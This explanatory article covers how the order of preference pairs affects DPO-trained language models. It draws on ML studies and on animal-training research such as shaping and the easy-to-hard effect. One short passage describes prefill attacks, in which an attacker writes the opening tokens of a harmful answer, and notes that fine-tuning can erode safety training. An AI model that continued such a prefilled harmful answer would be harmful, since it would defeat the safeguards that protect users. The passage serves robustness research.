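# What the order of preference data does to learned values

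## Preference pairs, curricula and the comparison with animal training

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no settled way of answering people. Developers add one in several rounds of further training. One of these rounds is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Thousands of these pairs can make a model more polite, more thorough, or more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

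Developers usually present the comparisons in random order. A curriculum orders them by a rule instead, usually from easy to hard. Animal trainers have long worked in a similar way, accepting a rough version of a trick at first and then asking for a better one. Researchers who tried easy-to-hard curricula on preference data have reported better models, including some that generalize better to new situations. It is harder to tell whether the order caused the improvement, because a curriculum often also changes other parts of the training.

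### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout, while the rejected poem opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it immediately. The same model wrote both, but its prompt for the rejected poem left out the rule. In training, both poems appear under the full prompt.

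Most prompts contain no rule that a program could check, so a person or another language model reads both responses and picks one. Public datasets now use a model more often than a person. Some judges also score each response, say from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores is called the rating gap. A pair scored 5 and 2 is easy, while a pair scored 4 and 3 is hard because the responses differ less.

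A "chosen" response is one judged better than the alternative, so it can still be bad. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) drew its safety data from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because the label often recorded which response was more helpful. For example, when one prompt asks for US senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the rejected response politely declines and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. A curriculum changes the order of the pairs but not their labels, so flaws in the labels carry over into experiments on ordering.

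### How a model learns from pairs

The older method uses a reward model, a second network that gives each response a number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual form. The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5; if A's reward is higher by 2, it is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference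 model, because the scores are reliable only for text similar to what the reward model was trained on.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result. Write q for the probability that the reference model gives to a response, and β for the strength of the penalty. Whatever the rewards are, the language model that best balances reward against penalty gives each response a probability proportional to q × exp(reward/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(p/q), where p is the language model's own probability for the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The language model's probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model's scores:

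m = β × [log(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/q(rejected))]

loss = −log σ(m)

The quantity in square brackets is the reward margin, which measures how much further training has moved the model from the reference model towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one. Multiplying it by β gives the scaled margin, m. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a strength proportional to σ(−m).

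| Scaled margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 4.018 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Once a pair reaches a margin of 4, its weight has fallen to 0.018. A pair that the model orders wrongly keeps nearly its full weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

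A scaled margin of 4 can come from small changes in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Kumar and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the margin before scaling is 40. With two 200-token responses, the model reaches 40 if it makes each token of the chosen response about 10% more likely than the reference model does, and each token of the rejected response about 10% less likely.

These formulas do not include the rating gap, so a pair scored 5 against 1 has the same weight as a pair scored 4 against 3 if the model has the same margin on both. The weight does change with the model's progress so far. This is one way order could matter, since early pairs affect how much weight later ones get.

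The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. As Lambert explains, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more. The lost probability may go to text that resembles neither response, so a growing margin between the two is weak evidence that the model will write more answers like the chosen ones.

### Learned values and three tests of robustness

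When only a model's behaviour is observable, its learned values are its stable, trained tendencies to favour some responses over others. The term implies nothing about experience or belief. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly draws its conclusions for training and deployment from a model's behaviour rather than from how the model represents its objectives.

Researchers can measure even behaviour in more than one way. They can check which of two finished responses the model assigns a higher probability, or have a judge read what the model writes. Kumar and colleagues did both. The written answers are more reliable evidence, because the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall together.

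The claim that a preference is stable also needs testing. A preference is stable if it holds when circumstances change, and three kinds of change need separate tests.

The mildest is a prompt unlike those in the training data. Researchers do not always check that their test prompts are unfamiliar in this way, but Kumar and colleagues did. They trained a classifier to tell the prompts in three safety benchmarks from their own training prompts. It scored between 0.964 and 0.998, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.503 at separating two halves of the training data.

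A model can do well on unfamiliar prompts and still be vulnerable to attack, because an attacker searches for an input that makes the preference fail. In a prefill attack, for instance, the attacker writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue from there. Qi and colleagues had shown earlier that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response, which are the ones this attacker supplies.

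The remaining test is further training. Companies regularly fine-tune finished models for new jobs, and Qi and colleagues also found that even modest fine-tuning can compromise safety. Kumar and colleagues cite that finding, but they did not retrain their own models to see whether the preferences survived. Their evidence of robustness comes from unfamiliar prompts and attacks, so it does not directly show whether the preferences would last through further training.

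### Four meanings of "order"

Claims about the order of preference data can refer to quite different changes in training:

- The sequence of examples within a run. The model sees the same pairs the same number of times, but easy pairs tend to come before hard ones.
- Division into stages. The model finishes one block of data before it starts the next. The pairs inside a block may still come in random order, and the break between blocks gives researchers a chance to replace the reference model.
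- The sequence of different kinds of preference, such as training for helpfulness first and for harmlessness afterwards. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, describe methods of this sort as still nascent.
- The timing of preference training relative to other training. Lambert describes a common recipe in which the model first learns to follow instructions, then learns from preferences, and then practises on problems whose answers a program can check. A developer could move the preferences earlier, or spread them out.

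A finding about one of these need not hold for the others, and experiments often mix them. Curri-DPO, a 2024 method from Pattnaik and colleagues, moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages and updates the reference model between stages, so a gain over ordinary DPO could come from the order, the stages or the updates. Kumar and colleagues also trained models on an easy-to-hard sequence without stages, so they can separate these effects better than most.

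### Where the comparison with animals comes from

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour more frequent, such as food after a rat presses a lever. Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour once the reward stops. In shaping, the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour.

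The main attempt to apply this body of knowledge to preference training is *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a forum post by a neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, suggested writing it. The post offers six ideas in descending order of enthusiasm. The first is to begin preference training very early in a model's development. The next two are to mark the exact point where a response goes wrong, as a dog trainer's clicker marks the right moment, and to let the model retry a prompt straight after a bad answer. The others concern behaviour that carries over to too few situations or too many, and the extinction of learned behaviour. *Podcast with Divia Eden on operant conditioning*, an interview about dog training and related matters, also connects its subject to AI alignment, but only loosely.

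Easy-to-hard training is not among the six techniques. "Shaping sequences" appear only near the end, in a list of techniques that the neuroscientist left out because they seemed either very widely used already or less promising. The neuroscientist doesn't specify which reason applies to shaping. The neuroscientist also acknowledges not being an AI researcher, and revised the post after readers explained that a model's weights generally stay fixed once it is released. The post is a good source of hypotheses, but it contains no experiments on language models and offers no particular support for curricula.

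The comparison also has a serious weakness. In shaping, the trainer waits for the animal's natural variation to produce a slightly better attempt and rewards it immediately, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed file of responses written before training began. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, those responses at least come from the reference model, but they add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. Lambert gives a recent example in which the model being trained wrote neither the chosen nor the rejected responses. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

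A fixed dataset limits what a curriculum can do. Raheja and Pochhi point out that a model gets no learning signal from a good response that is missing from the dataset, whereas a method that samples from the model during training can find and reward one. Ordering fixed pairs from easy to hard only rearranges existing texts, so the standard can't be raised in response to what the model tries.

One advantage of a preference pair over a food reward is that it puts a better and a worse response to the same prompt side by side. The neuroscientist describes creating that contrast by hand. After a rat picks the wrong door, the trainer shows it where the food was and immediately repeats the trial.

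Some methods for training language models more closely resemble animal training. Reinforcement learning with a reward model scores responses that the language model has just written, and online versions of DPO generate new responses during training. But Curri-DPO and the experiments of Kumar and colleagues use pairs fixed in advance.

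## How animal trainers raise the standard in steps

Shaping starts from whatever the animal already does. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how to teach a pigeon to peck a particular spot in its box. An untrained pigeon may never touch the spot, so a trainer who rewarded only pecks there might never give any food. Skinner first gave food when the bird turned slightly towards the spot, from any part of the box. The bird then turned that way more often.

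Skinner next withheld the food until the bird also moved slightly towards the spot. He then gave food only for positions closer and closer to the spot, then only when the bird moved its head forward, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. Psychologists call this successive approximation. It works because each standard changes what the bird is likely to do next. A pigeon on the far side of the box will almost never peck the spot, but once it has learned to stand in front of the spot with its head forward, it needs only one more small movement.

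Withholding food also seems to make the bird try new things, which gives the trainer more to choose from. According to Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010), the best-established generalization about variation in behaviour is that it increases during extinction. Researchers have seen this in pigeons, rats and people. The cause is less clear. An animal in extinction expects less reward, gets less and responds at a different rate, and any of these could produce the variation.

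Pecking is rather easy to teach. Brown and Jenkins found in 1968 that pigeons start pecking a key if it lights up shortly before food arrives, even though the food does not depend on the pecks. Sequences of actions better show why shaping is needed. Tong, Iyer and colleagues, in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, give the example of a dog that must roll, fetch and sit in that order. The dog can do all three but is unlikely to do them in the right order by chance. The odds get worse quickly as the sequence grows. If one of eight equally likely actions is correct at each of ten steps, an untrained learner will complete the sequence about once in a billion attempts.

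DPO mostly avoids this problem of finding the right behaviour at all, because the chosen response is already in the dataset.

### Steps that are too large or too small

If a trainer raises the standard too fast, the animal keeps failing, stops getting food, and begins to lose the behaviour it had already learned. A trainer who stays too long at one level can end up with an animal that performs the intermediate behaviour very reliably but doesn't progress further. *The Basic Elements of Shaping*, a guide for sports coaches, treats knowing how long to reward each approximation as part of the skill.

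The evidence for the "too slow" error is mostly trainers' experience. *You Get What You Pay For*, an article by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, describes students who make good progress shaping a pigeon's key peck and then get stuck. This account isn't a controlled comparison of slow and fast training.

Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues, in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck* (1980), did make such a comparison. Their pigeons pecked at a response area ten inches wide, and only pecks in certain places earned grain. The researchers moved the rewarded place back and forth across the area. They varied the size of each move from 0.5 to 3 inches, and the number of rewards a bird collected before the next move from 25 to 400. They made some comparisons between birds and others within the same bird.

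Larger steps moved the pecks further at every size tested. Fast steps worked about as well as slow ones, so the most efficient training used large, rapid changes. Crossing the whole area in half-inch steps would take 500 rewards at 25 per step and 8,000 at 400 per step.

Neither pacing error shows up in these results. Even a three-inch jump, almost a third of the area, did not stop the birds from learning. Nor did 400 rewards for pecking in one place stop them from learning to peck elsewhere, so the main drawback of going slowly was the extra time. But this shaping was easy because the pigeons already knew how to peck and only had to change where they did it. The experiment can't rule out trouble when a step requires something the animal has never done.

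Moving quickly also helped in a more recent experiment. *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping* compared three schedules for teaching a learner to click on a target, all of which gradually narrowed the range of clicks that earned a reward. Narrowing the range quickly at first worked best, a steady rate came second, and leaving it wide for longer came last. In most trials, though, every click eventually landed inside the target, so the schedule mainly affected how quickly learners got there rather than what they finally learned.

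### A standard set by the animal's own record

Experienced trainers judge the next step by eye, so two trainers may treat the same animal differently, which makes shaping hard to study. In 1973 the psychologist John Platt developed percentile schedules, a class of procedures that replaced this judgment with a calculation. Galbicka explains in *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994) that these schedules make training consistent across trainers and sessions while still adjusting to each individual.

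The trainer picks two numbers: m, how many recent responses to remember, and w, the share of responses to reward. The procedure is then:

1. Calculate k = (m + 1)(1 − w).
2. When the animal responds, count how many of the last m responses the new one beats.
3. Give a reward if it beats at least k of them.
4. Add the new response to the record, drop the oldest one, and repeat.

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to hold eye contact for longer, remembers the last nine attempts (m = 9) and wants to reward half of all attempts (w = 0.5). Then k = 5, so a new attempt must beat at least five of the last nine to earn a treat. If those nine lasted 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 seconds, an attempt of 2.1 seconds earns a treat, while one of 1.9 seconds beats only four and does not. As longer attempts replace shorter ones in the record, 2.1 seconds will no longer earn a treat.

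The formula holds if the dog's behaviour isn't changing and its attempts are independent, because a new attempt is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among itself and the previous nine. An attempt in any of the top five ranks beats at least five earlier ones, so the chance of a reward is 5/10, which is w.

A percentile schedule therefore guards against the "too fast" error. If the dog has a bad day, poor attempts fill the record and the standard falls. The guaranteed reward rate is only approximate, because a dog that improves steadily keeps beating its recent record and earns rewards on more than half its attempts, while one that is getting worse earns them on fewer.

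*Response acquisition* (Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers, 1993) used a version of this schedule with 30 rats. Each rat pressed a left lever some number of times and then pressed a right lever to end the trial. At first the rats got a food pellet on a third of trials regardless of what they did, and they averaged about three left presses per trial. The researchers then set a target of 12. They compared each run of presses with runs from the last 24 trials that were on the same side of the target, and gave a pellet if the new run was closer to 12 than about two thirds of them. Comparing only runs on the same side let them correct rats that overshot as well as rats that fell short.

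The average run rose to about ten, and 29 of the 30 rats learned to make runs near the target. They gained nothing overall, because the chance of a pellet was still one third per trial and longer runs meant much more work for each pellet. A theory that considers only the total reward an animal gets for its effort would predict short runs. The rats changed their behaviour because, among the runs they were making at the time, the ones closer to 12 earned food.

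A percentile schedule rewards an attempt for being better than other recent attempts, even if all of them are poor. A preference pair similarly marks a response as better than one alternative. In a fixed dataset, though, that alternative never improves, whereas the rats' own attempts did.

The share of rewarded responses matters too. In *Dissecting the Percentile Schedule Equation*, Milyko (2011) tested values of w of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on college students doing a simple computer task. With nine remembered responses, a new response would have to beat nine, five or one of them, respectively, to earn a reward. In the experiment with positive reinforcement, the 0.5 and 0.9 conditions gave similar results, and both produced bigger gains in speed and better accuracy and stability than the 0.1 condition, which rewarded only the very best attempts.

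### A teacher that goes back to easier tasks

In both pacing errors, the standard moves in one direction. Tong and colleagues used simulated students instead of animals to study whether it should. In their main task, a student must learn a sequence of actions and gets a reward only if it performs every required action correctly. The teacher decides how many actions to require and sees only whether the student succeeded or failed.

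The student's chance of choosing correctly at a given step is σ(q + ε), where σ is the logistic function also used in the DPO loss. Here q is what the student has learned, which starts at zero, and ε is its innate bias towards the correct action, which is lower for harder tasks. If K actions are equally likely at first, ε is −log(K − 1).

The obvious teaching strategy is to add one action whenever the student's recent success rate passes a threshold. This worked well down to an ε of about −1.7, where an untrained student has a 15% chance of getting each step right, but failed abruptly below that. If an untrained student is equally likely to choose any action, this means the strategy works with six choices per step but not with seven.

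The reason is that failing at a new step can undo what the student has already learned. Suppose the student has mastered five actions and the teacher now asks for six. The student performs the first five correctly, gets the sixth wrong and gets no reward. The missing reward lowers the learned value of the fifth action, then the fourth, and so on back to the start. If the student finds the sixth action soon enough, rewards rebuild those values. Otherwise, it unlearns the sequence it had mastered.

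To find a better strategy, Tong and colleagues used a planning algorithm that estimates the student's hidden state from its successes and failures and simulates the results of different choices. The resulting teacher repeatedly returned to easier tasks before raising the difficulty again. It lowered the difficulty quickly when the student showed signs of unlearning, and it could teach students with an ε of −2.

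The planner needs a lot of computation, so the researchers turned its behaviour into a simple rule:

- If the success rate is high, make the task harder.
- If the success rate is lower but still improving, keep the task the same.
- If the success rate is no longer improving enough, make the task easier.

This rule did about as well as the planner on sequences of ten actions. It clearly beat the step-up strategy on the harder problems, and also beat four earlier algorithms that choose whichever task the student is improving on fastest.

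The researchers then used the same rule, without further tuning, to train neural networks on two navigation tasks: following a broken, winding scent trail and finding a target from occasional cues. On the trail task, the network learned nothing without a curriculum. The rule did better than both the step-up strategy and choosing at random from the same set of tasks. The step-up strategy came fairly close on the trail task, but the network it trained forgot more after each increase in difficulty.

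Both teachers could draw on the same tasks, so the comparison with random choice is good evidence that the choice of the next task can matter when rewards are rare. The best teachers kept departing from a fixed order from easy to hard and responded to how the student was doing, so the comparison isn't evidence for such an order. Curri-DPO, by contrast, only moves forwards through its three stages. Tong and colleagues designed their method with animal training in mind, but their experiments included no animals.

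Another reason to be careful about applying this result to DPO is that a hard preference pair still shows the model which response to favour. In the simulations, a task that is too hard gives the student no reward and damages what it knows. Moving to hard pairs too early wouldn't cause that problem in DPO, though it could cause others.

### Learning the parts before the whole

A curriculum can also teach the components of a task separately before combining them. For example, the task "if both stimuli are red, press right" combines a rule about colour, a rule about "both" or "either", and a rule about which way to press. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) studied this kind of curriculum with a mathematical model.

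In the model, a student makes T yes-or-no choices in a row and learns only from episodes in which every choice is correct. With T = 8, random guessing succeeds once in 256 episodes. The full task requires the student to learn several skills and how much weight to give each. Lee and colleagues compared training on the full task from the start with first training each skill to an expert level.

The time needed to learn K skills separately grows roughly as K × 2^(T−2), so each extra choice doubles it. Combining the skills afterwards is usually much quicker. Training directly on the full task also gets slower as T increases, and a skill improves slowly there if the student initially gives it little weight or if it contributes little to the correct answer.

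For example, suppose a task needs two skills with weights of 0.98 and 0.2, and the student starts with those weights reversed. By the researchers' approximation, learning the full task directly takes about 13 times as long as learning one skill. Learning the two skills separately takes twice as long as learning one, plus the time to combine them. Starting with the separate skills helps most when there are many individual choices and the student's initial weights are badly wrong.

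Learning the skills first also protected the student from some kinds of noise. Lee and colleagues added random errors to the updates for the skills and to the updates for the weights. Both methods failed when the errors in the skills were large and succeeded when all the errors were small. When only the errors in the weights were large, the student that had learned the skills first did much better, because it had already learned them without interference from the weights.

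Robustness to noise during training is not the same as the robustness of a finished model's preferences, which Lee and colleagues did not study.

Their result also depends on what the curriculum contains more than on its order. The skills in their model are independent, so it makes no difference which one the student learns first. Lee and colleagues expect order to matter when skills are related, but they did not model that case. An easy preference pair also isn't normally a component of a hard one. An easy pair, scored 5 and 2, may be about a recipe, and a hard pair, scored 4 and 3, may be about a legal question. To copy their method, a preference curriculum would need to separate qualities such as accuracy and tone and then teach the model to balance them.

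Lee and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey that found only marginal benefits from curricula on standard supervised learning benchmarks, where a model learns from labelled examples. Studies of reinforcement learning have found larger effects. DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, so it is closer to supervised learning in this respect.

### Learning to tell two things apart

In shaping, the learner has to produce the right behaviour before the trainer can reward it. In discrimination training, the trainer supplies two stimuli and the animal only has to learn which one leads to a reward. Tong and colleagues make a similar distinction. Laboratory animals spend much of their training learning the rules of a task, such as poking their nose into a port to begin a trial, and shaping helps with that. Choosing the stimuli that best teach the animal to see a difference is a separate problem.

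Preference pairs are much more like this second problem. A pair with a large rating gap is like a choice between black and white, and a pair with a small gap is like a choice between two similar greys.

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Transfer of a Discrimination Along a Continuum* (1952), Lawrence trained rats to choose between two brightnesses. Some rats trained on a difficult pair from the start, while others began with an easy pair and then moved to the difficult one. The rats that began with the easy pair did better on the difficult pair, even though both groups had the same total training and the easy-first rats had spent less of it on that pair. Psychologists now call this advantage the easy-to-hard effect. A gradual change from easy to difficult worked better than a sudden one.

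One explanation is attention. A rat facing two similar greys may not notice that brightness matters, and can easily settle into a habit such as always going left. When the two shades are very different, the difference in brightness is obvious, and the rat keeps attending to brightness as the difference shrinks. A rival explanation is that the rat learns a strong tendency to approach the bright stimulus and avoid the dark one, and that these tendencies spread to similar shades. In that case the rat doesn't need to learn which feature to attend to.

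Pashler and Mozer (2013), in *When Does Fading Enhance Perceptual Category Learning?*, found that starting with exaggerated differences does not always help people learn. When the stimuli varied only in the relevant feature, such as the length of a line, this method made training easier but did not improve performance on the final test. When the stimuli also varied in irrelevant ways, it improved final test performance considerably. This fits the attention explanation, since a learner needs help finding the relevant feature only if there are others to confuse it with. In one experiment, which used colours, the benefit faded after people stopped receiving feedback.

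Language model responses vary in many irrelevant ways, so preference data may well meet the conditions for an easy-to-hard effect. One risk is that the easy pairs will make length the obvious feature if their chosen responses are mostly longer.

In *The Easy-to-Hard Effect in Human and Rat Auditory Identification*, Liu and colleagues (2008) found that the effect extends beyond vision, to people and rats learning to identify sounds. But when an experiment compares easy-then-hard training with hard-only training, only the first group sees easy examples, so the benefit could come from seeing them at all rather than from seeing them first.

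Church and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal Dynamics in Auditory Perceptual Learning*, trained people to judge the rate of birdsong, using equally varied sets of sounds in different orders. People who heard the sounds from easy to hard did better on the difficult comparison, and on new comparisons, than people who heard them in random order or from hard to easy. This is about the most direct evidence from outside machine learning that order itself can improve the outcome of learning. However, the study concerns a single perceptual feature over a short period of training, which is very different from a model's preferences about honesty or harm.

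Terrace took gradual training further in *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"* (1963) and tried to prevent mistakes altogether. Pigeons earned food by pecking a red key and got nothing for pecking a green one. Terrace introduced the green key to some birds soon after they had learned to peck. The key was dark and appeared only briefly at first, then gradually became brighter and stayed on longer until it differed from the red key only in colour. Other birds first saw the green key at full brightness, or only after long training with the red key alone.

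The birds that were shown the green key both early and gradually made only a handful of mistakes, while the others made hundreds or thousands. The other birds also reacted emotionally to the green key, which the nearly error-free birds did not. Terrace varied the timing and the gradual change separately, so the experiment shows that neither was enough by itself. Experiments on preference data would need a similar design to show whether a benefit comes from the order of the pairs or from when preference training begins.

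Pigeons that had learned without errors had great difficulty adapting when the rules changed. Marsh and Johnson (1968) reversed the colours after training, so that the key that had never given food now did. These pigeons hardly ever pecked the key they had learned to ignore, so they rarely discovered that it now gave food.

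## Why the order of training data changes the final model

DPO on a fixed dataset uses the same preference pairs regardless of what the model has learned so far, but the order of the pairs can still change the final model. Each update depends on the model's current weights, so the same pair can produce a larger update, or one in a different direction, depending on which pairs came before it.

### Two training steps in opposite orders

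Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. A step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Suppose a model with parameters θ takes one step on dataset A and one on dataset B. Write g_A and g_B for the two gradients at the starting point. Gradients change as the parameters move, and the Hessians H_A and H_B, which contain the second derivatives of the two losses, measure how quickly. After the step on A, the parameters are θ − ηg_A, and the gradient of B there is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Adding the step on B, and then doing the same in the opposite order, gives:

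A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

difference ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The approximation leaves out terms of order η³ and higher. The expression in the last pair of brackets is a Lie bracket. The terms proportional to η cancel, and the largest remaining terms are proportional to η², so halving the learning rate cuts the effect of swapping two steps to about a quarter.

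We can calculate the effect of order exactly for a model with a single parameter, θ. The parameter starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The loss on A is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at +1, and the loss on B is ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1. Both losses have a curvature of 1.

| Order | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B then A | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The step on A moves the parameter to 0.5. It is now 1.5 away from B's target instead of 1, so the step on B is larger and carries it past zero to −0.25. The formula gives a difference of 0.25 × (−1 − 1) = −0.5, which matches the table.

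If A and B both pull towards +1 with the same curvature, both gradients are −1 and the bracket is −1 − (−1) = 0, so the model ends at 0.75 in either order. With many parameters, the order of two datasets can matter even if they have the same best point, provided their losses curve in different directions, but the effect shrinks as the model approaches that point.

Longer training has the opposite effect when the datasets disagree. Ten steps on A followed by ten on B leave the parameter at about −0.998, and the reverse order leaves it at about +0.998, so the earlier dataset has almost no effect on the final value. If training alternates single steps on A and B instead, the parameter swings between about −1/3 and +1/3.

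### Predicting which order is better

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used the formula to predict which order would give a lower loss on a third dataset, without training in both orders. The method takes the dot product of the Lie bracket and the third dataset's gradient, and a negative result means that A should come first.

In one test, Sweeney used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of subsets from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in both orders. The prediction was right in 352 of 356 cases with one training step on each subset, but in only 257 (72.2%) with 20 steps on each. Guessing would be right half the time. In a longer test on ordinary text with a Llama model, accuracy fell from 93.0% at one step to 65.3% at 50.

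These results show that order affects DPO as the mathematics predicts, at least over short distances. But a DPO run often has hundreds of steps, and the prediction gets worse well before that. Sweeney's language model experiments also mostly updated a small part of the final layer and used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, accuracy at 20 steps in the Llama test fell from 81.5% to 57.1%.

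Over a whole stage of training, the order effect is closely related to forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image-recognition networks on two tasks, A and B, in both orders. Training on B after A increased the loss on A by almost exactly the difference in A's final loss between the two orders. Kwapong points out that the setup nearly guarantees this match, because a network that learns A last ends near its best on A. The match can fail if the last stage is too short or too weak to bring the network to that point.

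### Order effects and the noise between runs

Random shuffling also changes the order of the data, so two runs on identical data can end in different places. AdamW makes this worse because it moves the model along a running average of recent gradients, so an early gradient contributes to more steps than a late one. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), the gradient at the start of a 16-step window has a weight of 0.815 on the result, compared with 0.100 for the gradient at the end. Swapping examples then has an effect proportional to the learning rate η, which is much larger than η² when η is small.

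Sweeney compared two training mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random shuffles of each. At the middle of three learning rates, comparing one shuffle of each mixture would have picked the wrong winner 33% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires about 15.7 × (noise/difference)² runs of each mixture. The difference here was about half the size of the noise, so that chance would require about 65 runs of each.

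The largest study of how such noise affects claims about order is *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 761 training runs on 12 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used worked solutions to teach the models to solve competition mathematics problems. For each pair of skills, such as algebra and combinatorics, they trained models on each skill alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on a random mixture. They then tested every model on both skills.

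In the main comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, order had the largest effect on algebra and combinatorics, one of six pairs of skills. The summed accuracy on the two skills was 0.062 higher when the model trained on combinatorics first. This difference, averaged over three random seeds, was more than three times the estimated standard error. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment twice, algebra first was better by 0.010 in one repeat, and combinatorics first was better by 0.015 in the other.

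This is a case of the winner's curse, in which the largest of several noisy results tends to be one that luck has inflated. The pair with the largest effect also had the noisiest results. Chen and colleagues estimate that, with one run of the experiment per side, a difference on that pair would have to be about 0.144 to be detected reliably, compared with 0.031 for a typical pair. On two of the six pairs, the effect changed direction between runs of the same experiment.

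Which order worked better also depended on how long the models had trained. The researchers tested the algebra and combinatorics models every 13 steps during the later stage of training, and the better order changed three times, at about steps 17, 43 and 112. The last change was within the noise, but the first two appeared in all three seeds. Across those two changes, the advantage swung from 0.112 for algebra first to 0.116 for combinatorics first. The better order changed at least once in all four pairs they tracked this way.

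With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of three, training on algebra first was better by 0.078, and by 0.067 in a repeat. So an order effect can be repeatable and still reverse with longer training. The shorter training doesn't represent practice well, though, because it left three of the four skills worse than they were before training.

### What a later stage makes a model forget

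Chen and colleagues found a more reliable difference between mixing two skills and training them in separate blocks. Mixing raised the total accuracy by 0.0483, or about 0.024 per skill. Mixing was better for all six pairs of skills, and in 17 of 18 combinations of pair and seed.

Forgetting of the skill trained first accounted for 76% of the advantage of mixing over blocks. The researchers had initially scored only the skill trained last, and on that measure mixing and blocks looked about the same. Developers of a staged preference curriculum could similarly miss what the model has lost on pairs from earlier stages if they test it only on the kind of hard pairs used in the final stage.

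The experiment doesn't show that random mixing is the best remedy. The researchers did not try adding a few problems from the earlier skill to the later block, which might preserve that skill as well as mixing does. Doubling the number of problems for one skill also raised accuracy on that skill by 0.0463, more than a better arrangement did.

### When parts of the data disagree

Chen and colleagues also created datasets whose parts conflicted, unlike algebra and combinatorics, which are different but compatible. They randomly split a set of mathematics problems into two halves, one with final answers written as numerals and the other with final answers written as words. Both conventions were correct, but a model can't follow both in the same answer.

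Training on the halves in separate stages instead of mixing them hardly changed how many problems the model solved, but it did change how the model wrote its answers. The share of correct answers that followed the convention trained last was about 27 percentage points higher after separate stages than after mixed training. When both halves used numerals, the difference was only 0.5 points.

A harsher version added 1 to the answers in one half of the data. The model followed the altered rule in 41% of its answers after training on the mixed data, and in 87% when the altered half came last. This resembles the one-parameter example, where mixing produces a compromise and training in separate stages leaves the model fitted to the last dataset.

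Experiments also tested several other explanations for the order effect. Spelling out all the answers made the task harder without creating a conflict, and the effect disappeared. Mixing algebra with physics did not produce it either, although that was only one pair of subjects. The effect appeared in models from 3 to 14 billion parameters and in a second model family, and it persisted when the dataset was rebuilt twice with a different random split.

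The conflict also mattered much less when training switched frequently between the two sources. Alternating blocks gave about the same result as full mixing over a 27-fold range of block lengths. The convention trained last had a clear advantage only after long stretches on one source, and that advantage was by far the largest when the stages were fully separate. A gradual shift in the data may therefore have a different effect from the same data split into stages.

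Writing the required convention into each prompt removed the effect almost entirely. The two halves then no longer paired the same input with different answers, so the model could learn both.

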